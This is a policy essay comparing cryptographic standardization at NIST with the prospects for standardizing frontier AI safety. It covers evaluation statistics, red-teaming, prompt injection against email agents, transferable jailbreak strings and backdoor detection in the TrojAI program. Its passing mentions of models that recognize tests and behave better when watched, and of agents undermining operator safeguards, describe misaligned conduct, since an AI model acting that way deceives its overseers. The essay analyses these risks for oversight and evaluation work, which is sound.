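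### Zero drafts

NIST's zero drafts pilot combines government drafting with industry consensus. It began in 2025 with two subjects: how to document models and datasets, and how to test AI systems. NIST asks outsiders for ideas, writes an early text and revises it after comments. It then offers the text to a private standards body, whose members may rewrite or reject it.

Having NIST write the first draft should save time, because a committee can start from a complete text. It also helps people who cannot spend years in meetings, since they can comment on NIST's draft. Whoever writes the first draft often has lasting influence. Dual_EC_DRBG, for example, entered ISO's standard through an American text. A careful first draft could bring good tests into an international standard in the same way.

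The committee could still remove whatever its members found expensive. For example, NIST's draft might require evaluators to report how many attempts they needed to defeat a safeguard, while the final version might ask them only to describe their "testing approach". NIST could embarrass the committee by publishing a comparison of the two texts. If the loss were serious, NIST could use the exception in the consensus-standards policy to issue its own version for federal agencies. Companies on the committee would then know that weakening the text might leave them with two standards to meet.

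## Can frontier AI safety be specified as precisely as encryption?

Cryptographers can state what a cipher has to achieve, what an attacker may do and roughly how much computation a successful attack would take. Nobody can yet do this for the overall safety of a frontier model, and NIST's documents on measuring AI are mostly about how to run and report a test properly. Some narrower subjects, such as protecting a model's weights or proving which version a laboratory tested, can be specified much more precisely, partly because they are already largely cryptographic problems.

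### What "secure" means for a cipher

An encryption standard can be precise because it has a formal goal, an attacker with defined abilities, a fixed algorithm and an attack cost that experts can estimate. The usual goal is that an attacker cannot tell which of two messages somebody encrypted, and cryptographers define this with a game. The attacker picks two messages of the same length, a referee encrypts one of them at random with a secret key, and the attacker sees the result and guesses which message it was. A blind guess is right half the time, so a scheme is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can do noticeably better.

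Caesar's cipher fails because an attacker can submit AA and AB, receive an encryption of one of them, and tell which it was. If the two letters of the result match, the message was AA. The attacker may also ask for encryptions of any message under the same key. This rules out any scheme that always encrypts a message the same way, because the attacker could ask for an encryption of AA and compare the two results. AES by itself always turns a given block into the same output under the same key, so programs combine it with a method that mixes in a number that changes each time.

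The game covers every kind of partial leak. For example, if a cipher revealed only whether an email accepted or declined an offer, the attacker could submit one email of each kind and win.

Most proofs in cryptography are conditional. In counter mode, a common way to use AES on long messages, the sender encrypts a series of numbers without repeating any and adds the results to the message. Mathematicians have proved that anyone who can beat counter mode in the game by more than a small margin can also tell AES from a randomly chosen scrambling of blocks. The margin grows with the amount of data and is roughly one in 8.6 billion for 2^48 blocks, or about 4.5 million gigabytes.

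Nobody has proved that AES is secure. A proof that any cipher with short keys resists every efficient attack would also settle whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in mathematics. Cryptographers rely instead on more than 25 years of failed attacks. According to the National Academies, NIST judged its post-quantum candidates the same way, by the research that attacked or supported each one. Such evidence can mislead cryptographers for a decade, as it did with SIKE, one of those candidates.

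The definition also leaves things out, including message length and the timing that the 2005 attack on AES exploited. But because the definition is exact, a careful reader can see both gaps.

### Where frontier models differ

In the same kind of game for a frontier model, the attacker would send requests and win if the model gave dangerous help with a biological weapon. The referee would have to decide which help is dangerous, and there is no agreed rule for this. An explanation of how viruses enter cells helps a medical student, but it also helps a terrorist very slightly. A fairer test would measure how much more the attacker could do with the model than without it, but the most direct way to measure this would be to let people try to make the weapon. A model that refused every request would never lose the game but would be useless, so a standard would also need to limit how many harmless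 requests a model may refuse.

A cipher that hides a drug dealer's messages is working correctly, because correctness doesn't depend on the user's purpose. But an AI model's explanation of a software flaw helps one reader repair the program and another attack it, and the model may have no way to tell the two readers apart. NIST's draft framework for evaluating AI systems starts from a similar difficulty. Its announcement, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), notes that requirements and evaluation methods can vary significantly from one field to another.

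A frontier model has no specification as exact as FIPS 197. Its developer chooses the data and the training method, and training then sets the weights. The developer may publish a description of how the model should behave, but nobody can derive a particular answer from it. Testers can only sample the model's behavior, which may vary with the tools it can use, the instructions an application adds, and chance.

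Models can also sometimes recognize a test. A cipher works the same way on an examiner's data as on a bank's, but Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had sometimes told evaluators it thought they were testing it. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

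The attacker is easier to define. In November, NIST (2026) released SP 2400-102, a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that focuses on AI agents and classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. A standard could use these categories to describe an attacker who has no copy of the model's weights and can send 10,000 requests. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, it could also assume that the attacker knows how the safeguards work.

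Estimating how much work an attack would take that person is much harder. A cipher's designer can choose a safety margin in advance by lengthening the key, but AI developers have no setting that reliably doubles the work of getting past a safeguard. Researchers have often defeated published safeguards by adapting their attacks to each one.

A standard can exist without a formal definition, though. NIST's predecessor adopted DES in 1977, five years before Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published the definition behind the two-message game. But everyone already agreed that an attacker who recovered the key had won, and knew that there were 2^56 keys to try. A few AI problems have an equally clear outcome, such as whether a hidden instruction makes an email-reading agent send out a confidential file. Even then, nobody can calculate how many emails a skilled attacker would need to succeed.

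### What 3,000 clean tests can prove

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 3,000 independent requests and the model fails on none of them. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent. The evaluator can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, after n independent trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

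At that limit, a service that answers ten million similar requests a day could still fail up to 10,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million trials without a failure. Lowering it to the one in 2^64 that cryptographers worry about would take about 5.5 × 10^19.

Even the limit of 1 in 1,000 depends on how the evaluator ran and graded the test. If the 3,000 trials were 300 questions asked ten times each, and the model always responds to a given question the same way, the repeats add no information and the limit is about 1 in 100. If the trials were independent but the grader overlooks half of all failures, the limit is about 1 in 500.

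A more serious problem is that the limit applies only to requests drawn in the same way as those in the test, whereas an attacker chooses requests likely to make the model fail. Suppose one in ten million requests of the kind in the test would get past the safeguards. A random sample of 3,000 has about a 0.03 percent chance of including one. An attacker who finds such a request can reuse it and post it online, where thousands of people can copy it. The failure rate among those people may be close to 100 percent, even though the test result was accurate.

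Persistence also helps an attacker. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the attacker has a 63 percent chance of getting through within 1,000 attempts and a 95 percent chance within 3,000. A model that only just meets the evaluator's limit would therefore probably fail against an attacker who makes as many attempts as the evaluator did.

Cryptographers judge a cipher's strength by its worst case, rather than by encrypting random files and counting failures. The two-message game lets the attacker choose the worst possible messages, and experts spend years looking for them. The nearest equivalent in AI is red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Red-teaming also looks for the worst case, but if five experts find nothing in 200 hours, that result can't be converted into a failure rate or into the number of hours a sixth expert would need to succeed.

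### What NIST has written about measurement

NIST's guidance so far is strongest on sampling. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's January 2026 announcement of the draft of AI 800-2, said that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results, and NIST asked readers which of the draft's practices were already established.

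Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft advises evaluators to record whether a benchmark measures what they care about or only a proxy for it. Under the draft, they would also give confidence intervals and avoid claims broader than the test supports. Internet access needs particular care because a model may look up the answers.

Proxies are a familiar problem in AI testing. NIST gives the example of evaluators who claim to have measured mathematical reasoning when they have measured accuracy on mathematics problems. The same mistake in a safety test could have serious consequences. A multiple-choice virology test measures what a model knows about viruses, but a model that scores well may still be poor at guiding a beginner through laboratory work.

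AI 800-2 focuses on what models can do. Princeton's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the draft, argues that accuracy is not enough and that NIST should make reliability a main objective. This is a strong objection for safety, because an agent that stays within its limits 99 times out of 100 has shown that it can follow them, but its operator may care more about the one time it didn't.

NIST has promised to disclose comments on its cryptographic drafts, but it did not plan to publish those it received on AI 800-2. Although commenters can publish their own, outsiders will find it harder to check whether NIST dealt with every objection.

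Other governments' guidance has similar gaps. The guide to evaluation practices from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red-teaming, tests of agents, and the interpretation of results. Red-teaming is the kind of AI testing most like cryptanalysis, so the guide does not help with the most important comparison between AI safety and encryption.

AI 800-3, a report from February 2026, is about statistics. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes it, says that evaluators often give a single score without making clear what it measures. The score could be benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in a test, or generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, has 198 questions. If a model gets 80 percent of them right, the usual formula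 gives a margin of error of about 5.6 percentage points for its generalized accuracy. A rival that scores 84 percent did better on this test, but might not do better on another set of similar questions.

NIST suggests that evaluators consider generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In a simple version, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer equals ability minus difficulty. An AI model with ability 2 would answer a question of difficulty 0 correctly 88 percent of the time and a question of difficulty 3 only 27 percent of the time. NIST tried the approach on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. In many cases it estimated the uncertainty more precisely, but it required more assumptions about the data.

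The method also shows whether a model's mistakes are consistent. NIST compared two sets of tasks, reading small tables and spotting invalid arguments, on which a group of models averaged about 83 percent. On the table-reading tasks, the models were more consistent when they answered the same question again, but their scores varied more from question to question. A similar analysis would be useful for safeguards. An attacker who finds one of the few requests that a model fails on every time can reuse it, while an attacker facing a model that occasionally fails on any request can keep asking until it does.

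Better statistics still do not account for attackers, however, because generalized accuracy measures performance on requests similar to those in the benchmark, and attackers have a strong incentive to send different ones.

For the most dangerous capabilities, evaluators need to measure uplift, which is how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. NIST released its draft guidance on measuring uplift, SP 2400-801, only in November 2026. A common method is a randomized trial in which researchers give some volunteers the model and others only internet access, then compare how many complete a harmless task that stands in for the dangerous one. Such trials need many people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5 to 10 percent, researchers would need about 430 volunteers in each group.

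Researchers do not yet agree on how to do this. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because different fields use it for different questions and it implies an improvement that the evidence may not show. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tried out a protocol on volunteers, concluded that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies and that a detailed description of how people use the model is more valuable. It argues that regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. That may be true of voluntary guidance, but a standard used to decide whether a developer could release a model would need one.

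### Subjects that are closer to cryptography

NIST could start with an easier subject, digital signatures, which already meet all four conditions that make encryption easy to standardize. The formal goal is that an attacker who has obtained signatures on any messages they choose still cannot produce a valid signature on a new one. A developer could sign the hash of a model's weights, and a hospital that bought the model could check that it had received the version a laboratory tested. FIPS 204 already specifies a suitable signature algorithm. Signatures that show where a picture or text came from are less useful, because anyone can remove them, and a missing signature does not show that a person made the work.

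Protecting weights also has a clear goal, to keep outsiders from getting a copy. Encryption protects weights on a disk, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model, so security also depends on staff, buildings and networks. Only part of this can be measured. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up a terabyte, which would take more than 11 days to steal at a megabyte a second. A standard could limit the outgoing data rate and require an alarm. It is harder to estimate how much money it would take to bribe an employee than how much computation it would take to break a cipher. The draft on AI data centers, SP 800-239, treats security as a shared responsibility of operators, tenants and model owners, but puts more emphasis on operators, according to Mondaq.

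Setting a format for incident reports requires agreement more than proof. The format could require the model's version, the tools it had, a log of its actions, and the harm that followed, and software could reject incomplete reports. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to study what AI incident reports should contain and to revise its main incident guide. The revised guide would have a part on cybersecurity incidents and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

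Responding to incidents still requires a definition of what counts as one. In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. According to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they cover agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine the rules, controls or safeguards an operator has set. People can use this definition without agreeing on what safe behavior is in general, because it compares the agent's conduct with its operator's rules, but it would miss an agent that did harm while following bad rules.

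Evaluation reports could also follow a fixed format while experts still disagree about the tests. The format could require the number of independent trials, the grader's error rate, whether the model had internet access, and how long the red team spent trying to defeat it. A buyer would then see whether "no failures" meant none in 3,000 trials or none in 50, which is consistent with a failure rate of about 6 percent. The format would make poor tests easier to recognize, though it could not fix them.

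### A ranking of possible standards

The table ranks these subjects and some harder ones by how well they meet the four conditions. The ratings are judgments. "Not needed" means a standard could work without the condition.

| Subject | Clear goal | Defined attacker | Fixed thing to check | Measurable cost or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Signatures on model files | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Evaluation report format | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes, missing or wrong entries |
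| 3. Incident report format | Mostly, once people agree what an incident is | Not needed | Yes | Yes, missing or wrong entries |
| 4. Protection of weights | Yes | Yes, by skill and resources | Partly | Partly |
| 5. Agents' resistance to hidden instructions | Yes, for listed actions | Yes | No | Only for known attacks |
| 6. Automated capability tests | Partly | Not needed | The questions, but not the model | Yes, for similar questions |
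| 7. Uplift | Partly | Partly, if volunteers resemble real attackers | No | Yes, with large trials |
| 8. Safeguards against misuse | Disputed | Partly | No | Not reliably |
| 9. Safe behavior in general | No | No | No | No |

Standards for the top four subjects would do the least to prevent a model from helping someone build a weapon. A developer could sign its model, guard the weights well and publish a complete evaluation report, and the model could still give dangerous advice. But they would make work on the other subjects easier. A signature shows which version a laboratory tested, and a common report format lets researchers combine results from several laboratories.

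For the lower subjects, NIST could standardize the procedure without setting the pass mark. A document on hidden instructions could specify how evaluators write the test emails, how many they send and what counts as a failure. Whether an agency may use an agent that fails once in 1,000 attempts depends on what the agent can access. A mistake with benefit records may do more harm than one with a lunch menu, and measurement alone cannot determine how much of that risk is acceptable. Congress or a regulator could set the limit and change it without NIST having to rewrite the test.

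## Who has the expertise to write the standards?

Most of the people who can judge a cryptographic standard work outside NIST, and they need little more than the published design and an ordinary computer. Outsiders may also have the skill to judge a frontier AI model, but the developer decides how much of the model they can see. NIST's AI center needs both access and knowledge from the companies whose models it tests.

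### Where cryptographers work

University researchers designed or broke many of the algorithms described so far, often with colleagues at companies such as IBM, Microsoft and NTT. The largest single group of cryptographers is probably at the NSA. Ronald Rivest called it the world's largest in his 2014 review for NIST, but Science reported in 2015 that outsiders can't verify how many mathematicians work there.

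Rivest thought NIST had "just a handful of cryptographers" at the time. He pointed to two guides that NIST had written with the NSA on how computers should agree on a shared key. In his view, NIST's own staff should easily have been able to write them, with at most a review by the NSA.

NIST then started hiring. Matthew Scholl, who ran its Computer Security Division, planned to add about 15 cryptographers over five years, according to FCW's *NIST is looking for a few good cryptographers* (2016). In June 2026, NIST's *Cryptographic Technology Group Staff* listed 29 people. Eight were associates, outside researchers who work with NIST, and one was the group's secretary. The other 20 were NIST employees, half of the 40 or so cryptographers that Rivest had suggested as a first goal.

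The smaller number of people may be enough to write the standards. The National Academies' review, *Computer Security Division* (2025), called the division's cryptographic expertise "adequate" and the group's work probably unmatched in the world. But about half the group was working on post-quantum algorithms, so other subjects may each depend on one or two people.

Recent cuts make that a serious weakness. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the division had 95 federal employees in February 2025, according to an unnamed source, and that an acting chief later replaced Scholl. CyberScoop reported that the division's parent laboratory had 289 staff by early 2026, after losing about 89, or nearly a quarter, in a year. If the only specialist in a branch of mathematics leaves, NIST will lack the in-house expertise to evaluate standards that rely on it, as it did when it adopted Dual_EC_DRBG.

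### Why outsiders can check a cipher

The history of SHA-1 shows how outsiders can make up for what NIST doesn't know. The NSA designed the original version, now called SHA-0, which NIST published in 1993. Two years later NIST issued a corrected version that also shifted some bits by one place. The NSA never published its reason for the change, and Rivest wasn't sure that anyone at NIST had ever known it.

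In 1998 two French researchers, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux, worked out what the change was probably for. They described a way to find two files with the same SHA-0 hash in about 2^61 steps instead of 2^80, and the method failed against the corrected version. They didn't have to carry out all 2^61 steps, because other cryptographers could follow the calculation and try parts of it on weakened versions of the function.

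A full demonstration sometimes takes far more computing power. When Google and a Dutch research institute produced the first pair of files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017, they used about 6,500 years of processor time and 110 years of graphics-processor time. But NIST had started to retire SHA-1 signatures more than a decade earlier because of a theoretical attack.

### Where AI researchers and computing power are

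AI expertise has moved toward companies. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in *Science* in 2023 that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs in North America went to industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable models in 2024, according to Stanford University's 2025 AI Index.

Computing power has also shifted toward companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that companies' share of the computing power in large AI systems rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. Its data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, so the exact share is uncertain. None of these figures covers safety researchers separately, and all of them are at least a year old.

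Outsiders can still find some flaws with few resources. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, used models with public weights to construct strings of odd-looking text that made those models answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on commercial chatbots whose weights the researchers had never seen. The work was close to cryptanalysis and required no help from the companies.

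Other claims are much harder to check from outside. A researcher with an ordinary account can't tell whether a developer trained its model on the questions in a safety test, or what the model could do without its safeguards. An evaluator who checks only whether an AI agent booked the right flight can also miss a huge mistake along the way, Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press. Finding the mistake requires a record of every step, which the developer may not share.

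| What an outsider needs | To check a cipher | To check a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| The design | Anyone can download it | The developer usually keeps the weights and training details secret |
| Permission | None | An account, which the developer can close |
| Computing power | Often a laptop, sometimes a large cluster | Little for a few attacks, a great deal for large tests or training |
| A way to repeat the result | The algorithm never changes | The developer may change or withdraw the model |

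Cost alone can prevent a thorough test. If each trial of an agent cost $5, a test of 3,000 trials would cost $15,000, which a university group could afford. The three million trials needed to rule out a failure rate above 1 in a million would cost $15 million.

### CAISSI's position in late 2026

The government can see more than a university can because developers have agreed to give it access. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman* names five companies that work with NIST's AI center: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The center, then called CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations when it announced its latest agreements in May 2026. It can also draw on experts from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce.

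The evaluations provide real experience, though their number doesn't show how thorough each one was. CAISI described the agreements as a way to share information and encourage "voluntary product improvements", so a developer can decide for itself what to do about a bad result.

The center is small and has had trouble keeping a leader. The Associated Press reported in November that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, and that staff had left. In April a new director lost the job within days of starting. Chris Fall took over and resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to the Financial Express. Arvind Raman, who heads NIST, has been acting director since.

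The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models performed, and by August members of Congress were asking why. NIST still releases the center's guidance, such as November's draft on measuring uplift, but that doesn't replace the missing reports. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. It pointed instead to President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers. Some people told the AP that closer ties to the White House could bring the center more prominence and money. Others feared that officials would soften its findings to suit the industry.

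### Would the center end up trusting the developers?

An agency without enough experts tends to rely on whoever has them, as NIST relied on the NSA. If CAISI had too few experts, it would likely rely on the AI developers.

Suppose the center tests whether a model can break into a computer network, and the model fails. The model may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have given it poor tools, badly worded instructions or too little time. The developer's engineers are most likely to know which. Without their help, the center may report that a dangerous model is safe, but asking for it means asking a company to help produce a result that could delay its product.

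The comparison with the NSA is limited because the NSA could gain from a secret weakness in a standard, whereas a developer whose model causes a disaster will suffer for it. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, perhaps because approval from a capable agency is worth more. The center also deals with five rival companies, so it can compare what they tell it. But all five would benefit from tests that are cheap and easy to pass, so their rivalry offers little protection against such tests.

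In another respect, CAISI's position is worse than NIST's was. The Dual_EC_DRBG algorithm was public, so academics and company researchers found its flaws even though NIST had no specialist of its own. If CAISI overlooks a flaw in an unreleased model, few other people can find it. Some developers invite independent evaluators, but the Associated Press noted that the companies can limit those evaluators' access or stop using them.

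The government has some power over developers. In June the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, according to the Financial Express. But such restrictions don't help an evaluator understand how a model works, and they may make a company less willing to share information.

### Is it enough to be a good judge?

A natural reply is that NIST needs only enough expertise to judge other people's work. Its competitions support this, since outsiders designed AES, SHA-3 and Ascon, and NIST's staff chose well among the entries. Vint Cerf of Google, another of the 2014 reviewers, similarly wanted NIST to be able to evaluate an algorithm's strengths and weaknesses without depending on the NSA.

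Dual_EC_DRBG shows that evaluating a standard may take little specialist knowledge, but that lacking this knowledge can do serious harm. The trapdoor follows from one line of algebra, which researchers at two companies had worked out for themselves. One specialist on NIST's staff could have explained it to the others. It is therefore more important for a cryptographic agency to have expertise in every branch of the subject than to have a large staff in any one branch.

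Judging an AI model takes more than this, because the evidence often doesn't exist until someone runs the experiment. An entrant in a cipher competition submits a design and an analysis, rivals publish attacks, and NIST's staff can do much of their work by reading. A developer can submit a report on its own safety tests, but nobody can tell from the report alone whether the testers tried hard enough. The center would have to repeat some of the tests and write new ones, which requires engineers who have worked with large models, specialists in biology and computer security, and plenty of computing power.

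NIST has long experience of measurement, and its reports on benchmarks suggest that its current staff could write a sound standard for sampling or for reporting results. A standard for finding abilities that a model conceals would be far more difficult, because most of the people who best understand how training produces such behavior work for the developers.

### What outside help would have to supply

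A right of access would help most, since skill cannot replace it. The center would need the version the developer plans to release and one without safeguards, several weeks before release. It would also need complete records of what agents did, enough computing time for large tests, and permission to train the model further, because extra training can reveal abilities that ordinary questions do not. It would have to search the training data to check for contaminated tests. The developer should keep each tested version available so that others can repeat the work later, and should be able to block the center from publishing only those details that would help an attacker.

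Companies will worry about their secrets, and some of that worry is reasonable. Edwards reported that in March the center began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate models while keeping data confidential. Such a system might let the center test a model without showing its questions to the developer or seeing the model's weights.

Secondments, in which a company or university temporarily lends an employee to the government, could give the government practical knowledge of how developers train models. In 2014, Steven Lipner of Microsoft recommended that NIST bring in visiting experts, but only to supplement a strong permanent staff. An engineer on loan from a developer should not judge that developer's models, and probably shouldn't see a rival's secrets either. With only five companies in the program, those two rules would leave the engineer little to do except design general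 methods and train the center's staff. A recently retired engineer or an academic would be easier to use, if they held no shares in a developer.

Ellen Richey of Visa suggested safeguards for advisers with divided interests, such as the NSA and companies that own relevant technology. Under her proposals, NIST could record what these advisers contributed, have someone else review it, and keep them out of final decisions about it. The same safeguards would suit secondments.

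An outside panel could provide independence and cover more subjects than a small staff can, but its members would have to be paid. Bart Preneel warned that NIST was already publishing more cryptographic documents than researchers had time to follow, and proposed short contracts for experts to examine particular drafts, as Japan's cryptographic evaluation program did. A panel can also keep the best people out of a competition. Lipner pointed out that leading cryptographers might prefer to compete, and that in fairness nobody should both advise on a competition and enter it. Losing experts this way would be a bigger problem in AI, which has fewer independent experts to choose from. Panel members would also need the same access to models and computers as the center, or they could only comment on what the developers chose to show them.

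## What would a NIST competition for AI safety methods look like?

A NIST competition for AI safety could compare techniques that make models safer, methods for evaluating them, or finished models. Nobody seems to have published a proposal for NIST to choose an AI safety standard by open competition. The closest proposal is Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. It suggests a $250 million pilot, led by the Defense Department, to test leading developers' models for hidden triggers and assess the tools for preventing them. The pilot would not select a method for everyone to use.

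### Techniques, evaluation methods and models

A safety technique is something a developer applies to a model, such as a filter that blocks requests about pathogens. Of the three, it is the most like a cipher, because rivals can attack it and other developers can adopt the winner.

To fairly judge a method for measuring a danger or a safeguard, the organizers need cases where they already know the answer. Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, open from September to November 2026, works this way. Entrants submit code that predicts whether an AI system answered a question correctly, and the organizers compare the predictions with recorded answers they have never released. They score each prediction by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so a 90 percent prediction receives a penalty of 0.01 points if the system was right and 0.81 if it was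 wrong. The ten best teams must publish their code to appear in the final ranking.

NIST's AI center has not used competitions for AI safety methods. It drafts guidance and takes comments, or works with a partner. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, which the center developed with the company Scale AI. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes, and Scale has run it on about 30 models. Scale withholds the data so that developers can't train on it. DualChem had no competitors, so it is hard to know whether another design would have measured the danger better.

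A competition between finished models would produce a ranking rather than a standard. A ranking shows which model scored highest on certain tests on a certain date, while a standard describes how to build or check something, including models that don't exist yet. A ranking also has no pass mark, so an unsafe model could still come first. In 2000 NIST chose a cipher that any company could build into its products. If it had chosen the best encryption product instead, the other vendors would have gained no method they could use.

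### TrojAI

The closest precedent is TrojAI, a program that IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, started in 2020. IARPA paid research teams to write software to detect backdoors in AI models, which it called trojans, and NIST led the testing. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a sticker on a road sign or a particular phrase. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes the results.

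The organizers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The largest had nine billion parameters. In a typical round, NIST released some models and disclosed which had backdoors, kept a second set for scoring, and held back a third to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the second. Teams submitted their detectors as programs, which NIST ran in a virtual machine with no internet access so that teams could not inspect the withheld models by hand or copy them.

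Most detectors took one of two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but it got worse as models grew. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the bad behavior. It takes far more computation but was probably more successful.

The scoring rule affected what the teams worked on. NIST's first score heavily penalized confident mistakes, and teams spent a lot of time adjusting their stated probabilities instead of finding more backdoors. NIST later switched to a measure of how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones. For rounds on removing backdoors, it multiplied the share of the trigger's success that a method eliminated by the share of the model's accuracy that survived. A method that eliminated 90 percent of the trigger's success and kept 80 percent of the accuracy would score 0.72. Without the accuracy factor,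 a team could have won with a method that disabled the trigger by making the model useless.

A detector that did well in one round could still fail on slightly different models. In a 2024 round on language models, four teams' detectors separated the clean and backdoored models perfectly. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on backdoored models whose triggers worked less reliably, and one did about as well as guessing. The original test had only 12 models, and only 12 models had the less reliable triggers. In an earlier round on question-answering models, less reliable triggers lowered most scores only slightly.

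False alarms were a problem throughout. Some clean models had learned misleading shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass, and detectors flagged these as backdoors. Nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor with certainty.

TrojAI produced public datasets, published research and a tested way of running a contest. Reese and colleagues call for standardized testing of AI security, but no TrojAI detector seems to have become a standard. The field may not be ready for one. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), which presents a new scanner for backdoors in language models, notes that researchers have not agreed on a practical defense that works at scale.

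### Face recognition and the new AI evaluation program

NIST has tested face recognition software for more than two decades. Its current tests run continuously, and in the main ones a developer may enter a new program every four months, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016). Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT* counts 814 programs from 296 developers between 2017 and 2022 in one test, where programs judge whether two photos show the same person. NIST sets the same false match rate for every program and compares how often each one fails to recognize a true match. Without a fixed rate, a developer could avoid missed matches by submitting a program that accepts almost every pair of photos.

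NIST found that face recognition programs became 20 times better at searching a database for a matching photo between 2014 and 2018. Much of the improvement came from general advances in machine learning, but NIST's tests let buyers see it. For a 2019 report, NIST ran nearly 200 programs on more than 18 million photos and found that many made more mistakes with some demographic groups than with others, a fault that an overall ranking can hide.

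The rankings don't show whether a program is good enough for a given use. In early 2026 a program from Iris ID ranked 112th out of more than 350 in its best category, yet it missed only about 1 percent of true matches, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. That error rate might be acceptable for unlocking a phone but unacceptable for a border gate with 50,000 travelers a day, where it would turn back 500 honest people. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017) states that naming a product does not imply endorsement. Vendors advertise their ranks anyway, as Idemia did in August 2026 when it claimed first place in most scenarios (SecurityWorldMarket, *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results*, 2026).

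None of these rankings became a standard. A separate track on face image quality may have come closer, because it tested 20 specific measures and ISO published a standard on the same subject in 2025. NIST's fingerprint tests are a better model. Federal identity cards store fingerprints in a standard format, and NIST checks whether each vendor's program can write and match that format accurately enough to pass, regardless of how it ranks against the others.

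NIST launched its newest program, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. Outside organizations supply a task and unpublished data, developers supply models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores. The program began with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tasks (NIST, 2026). The first three involve images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST warns in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* that scores on so few tasks may not carry over to others. The program is too new to have led to a standard, and it ranks models rather than safety methods. But it could meet a safety competition's greatest need by providing a neutral place to run entrants' programs on unpublished data.

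### A hypothetical call for backdoor detectors

Suppose NIST wanted a standard method for finding backdoors in language models that write code. This example and its numbers are hypothetical.

| Part of the call | Terms |
|---|---|
| Behavior to detect | A trigger of up to 20 words makes the model add one of several listed security flaws to its code at least 10 percent of the time. Without the trigger, this happens less than 0.1 percent of the time. |
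| What the attacker can do | Change the training data or the weights. The attacker knows how the detector works, but not the random choices it makes in a particular run. |
| What the detector's user has | The weights and 24 hours on a server with eight AI chips, but no clean copy of the model and none of its training data |
| Submission package | A full specification, source code, a program NIST can run, the designers' own attacks on it, and a royalty-free license |
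| Public models | 200, half of them with backdoors, with the answers |
| Withheld models | 400 for interim scores and 2,000 for the final, half of each with backdoors |
| Attacks by rivals | Two rounds of four months each |
| False alarm limit | At most 4 of the 1,000 clean models in the final |
| Selection rule | The highest detection rate on the kind of backdoor that the detector finds hardest, with a minimum of 80 percent. NIST may choose nobody. |
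| Review date | 12 months after publication, or within 60 days of a confirmed attack that cuts detection of any kind of backdoor below 50 percent |

Because the flaws are listed, software can check whether a trigger works, and nobody has to judge what counts as dangerous code. The 10 percent threshold includes unreliable triggers, which one of the best TrojAI detectors failed on. These triggers still matter because an attacker who can try one hundreds of times doesn't need it to work every time.

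The user gets no clean copy because most buyers wouldn't have one. TrojAI's evaluators found detection much easier when a team could compare a modified model with its original. For the same reason, NIST would have to start from many unrelated models. If all 1,000 clean models were slight variations on one original, a detector might pass them only because it recognized that original.

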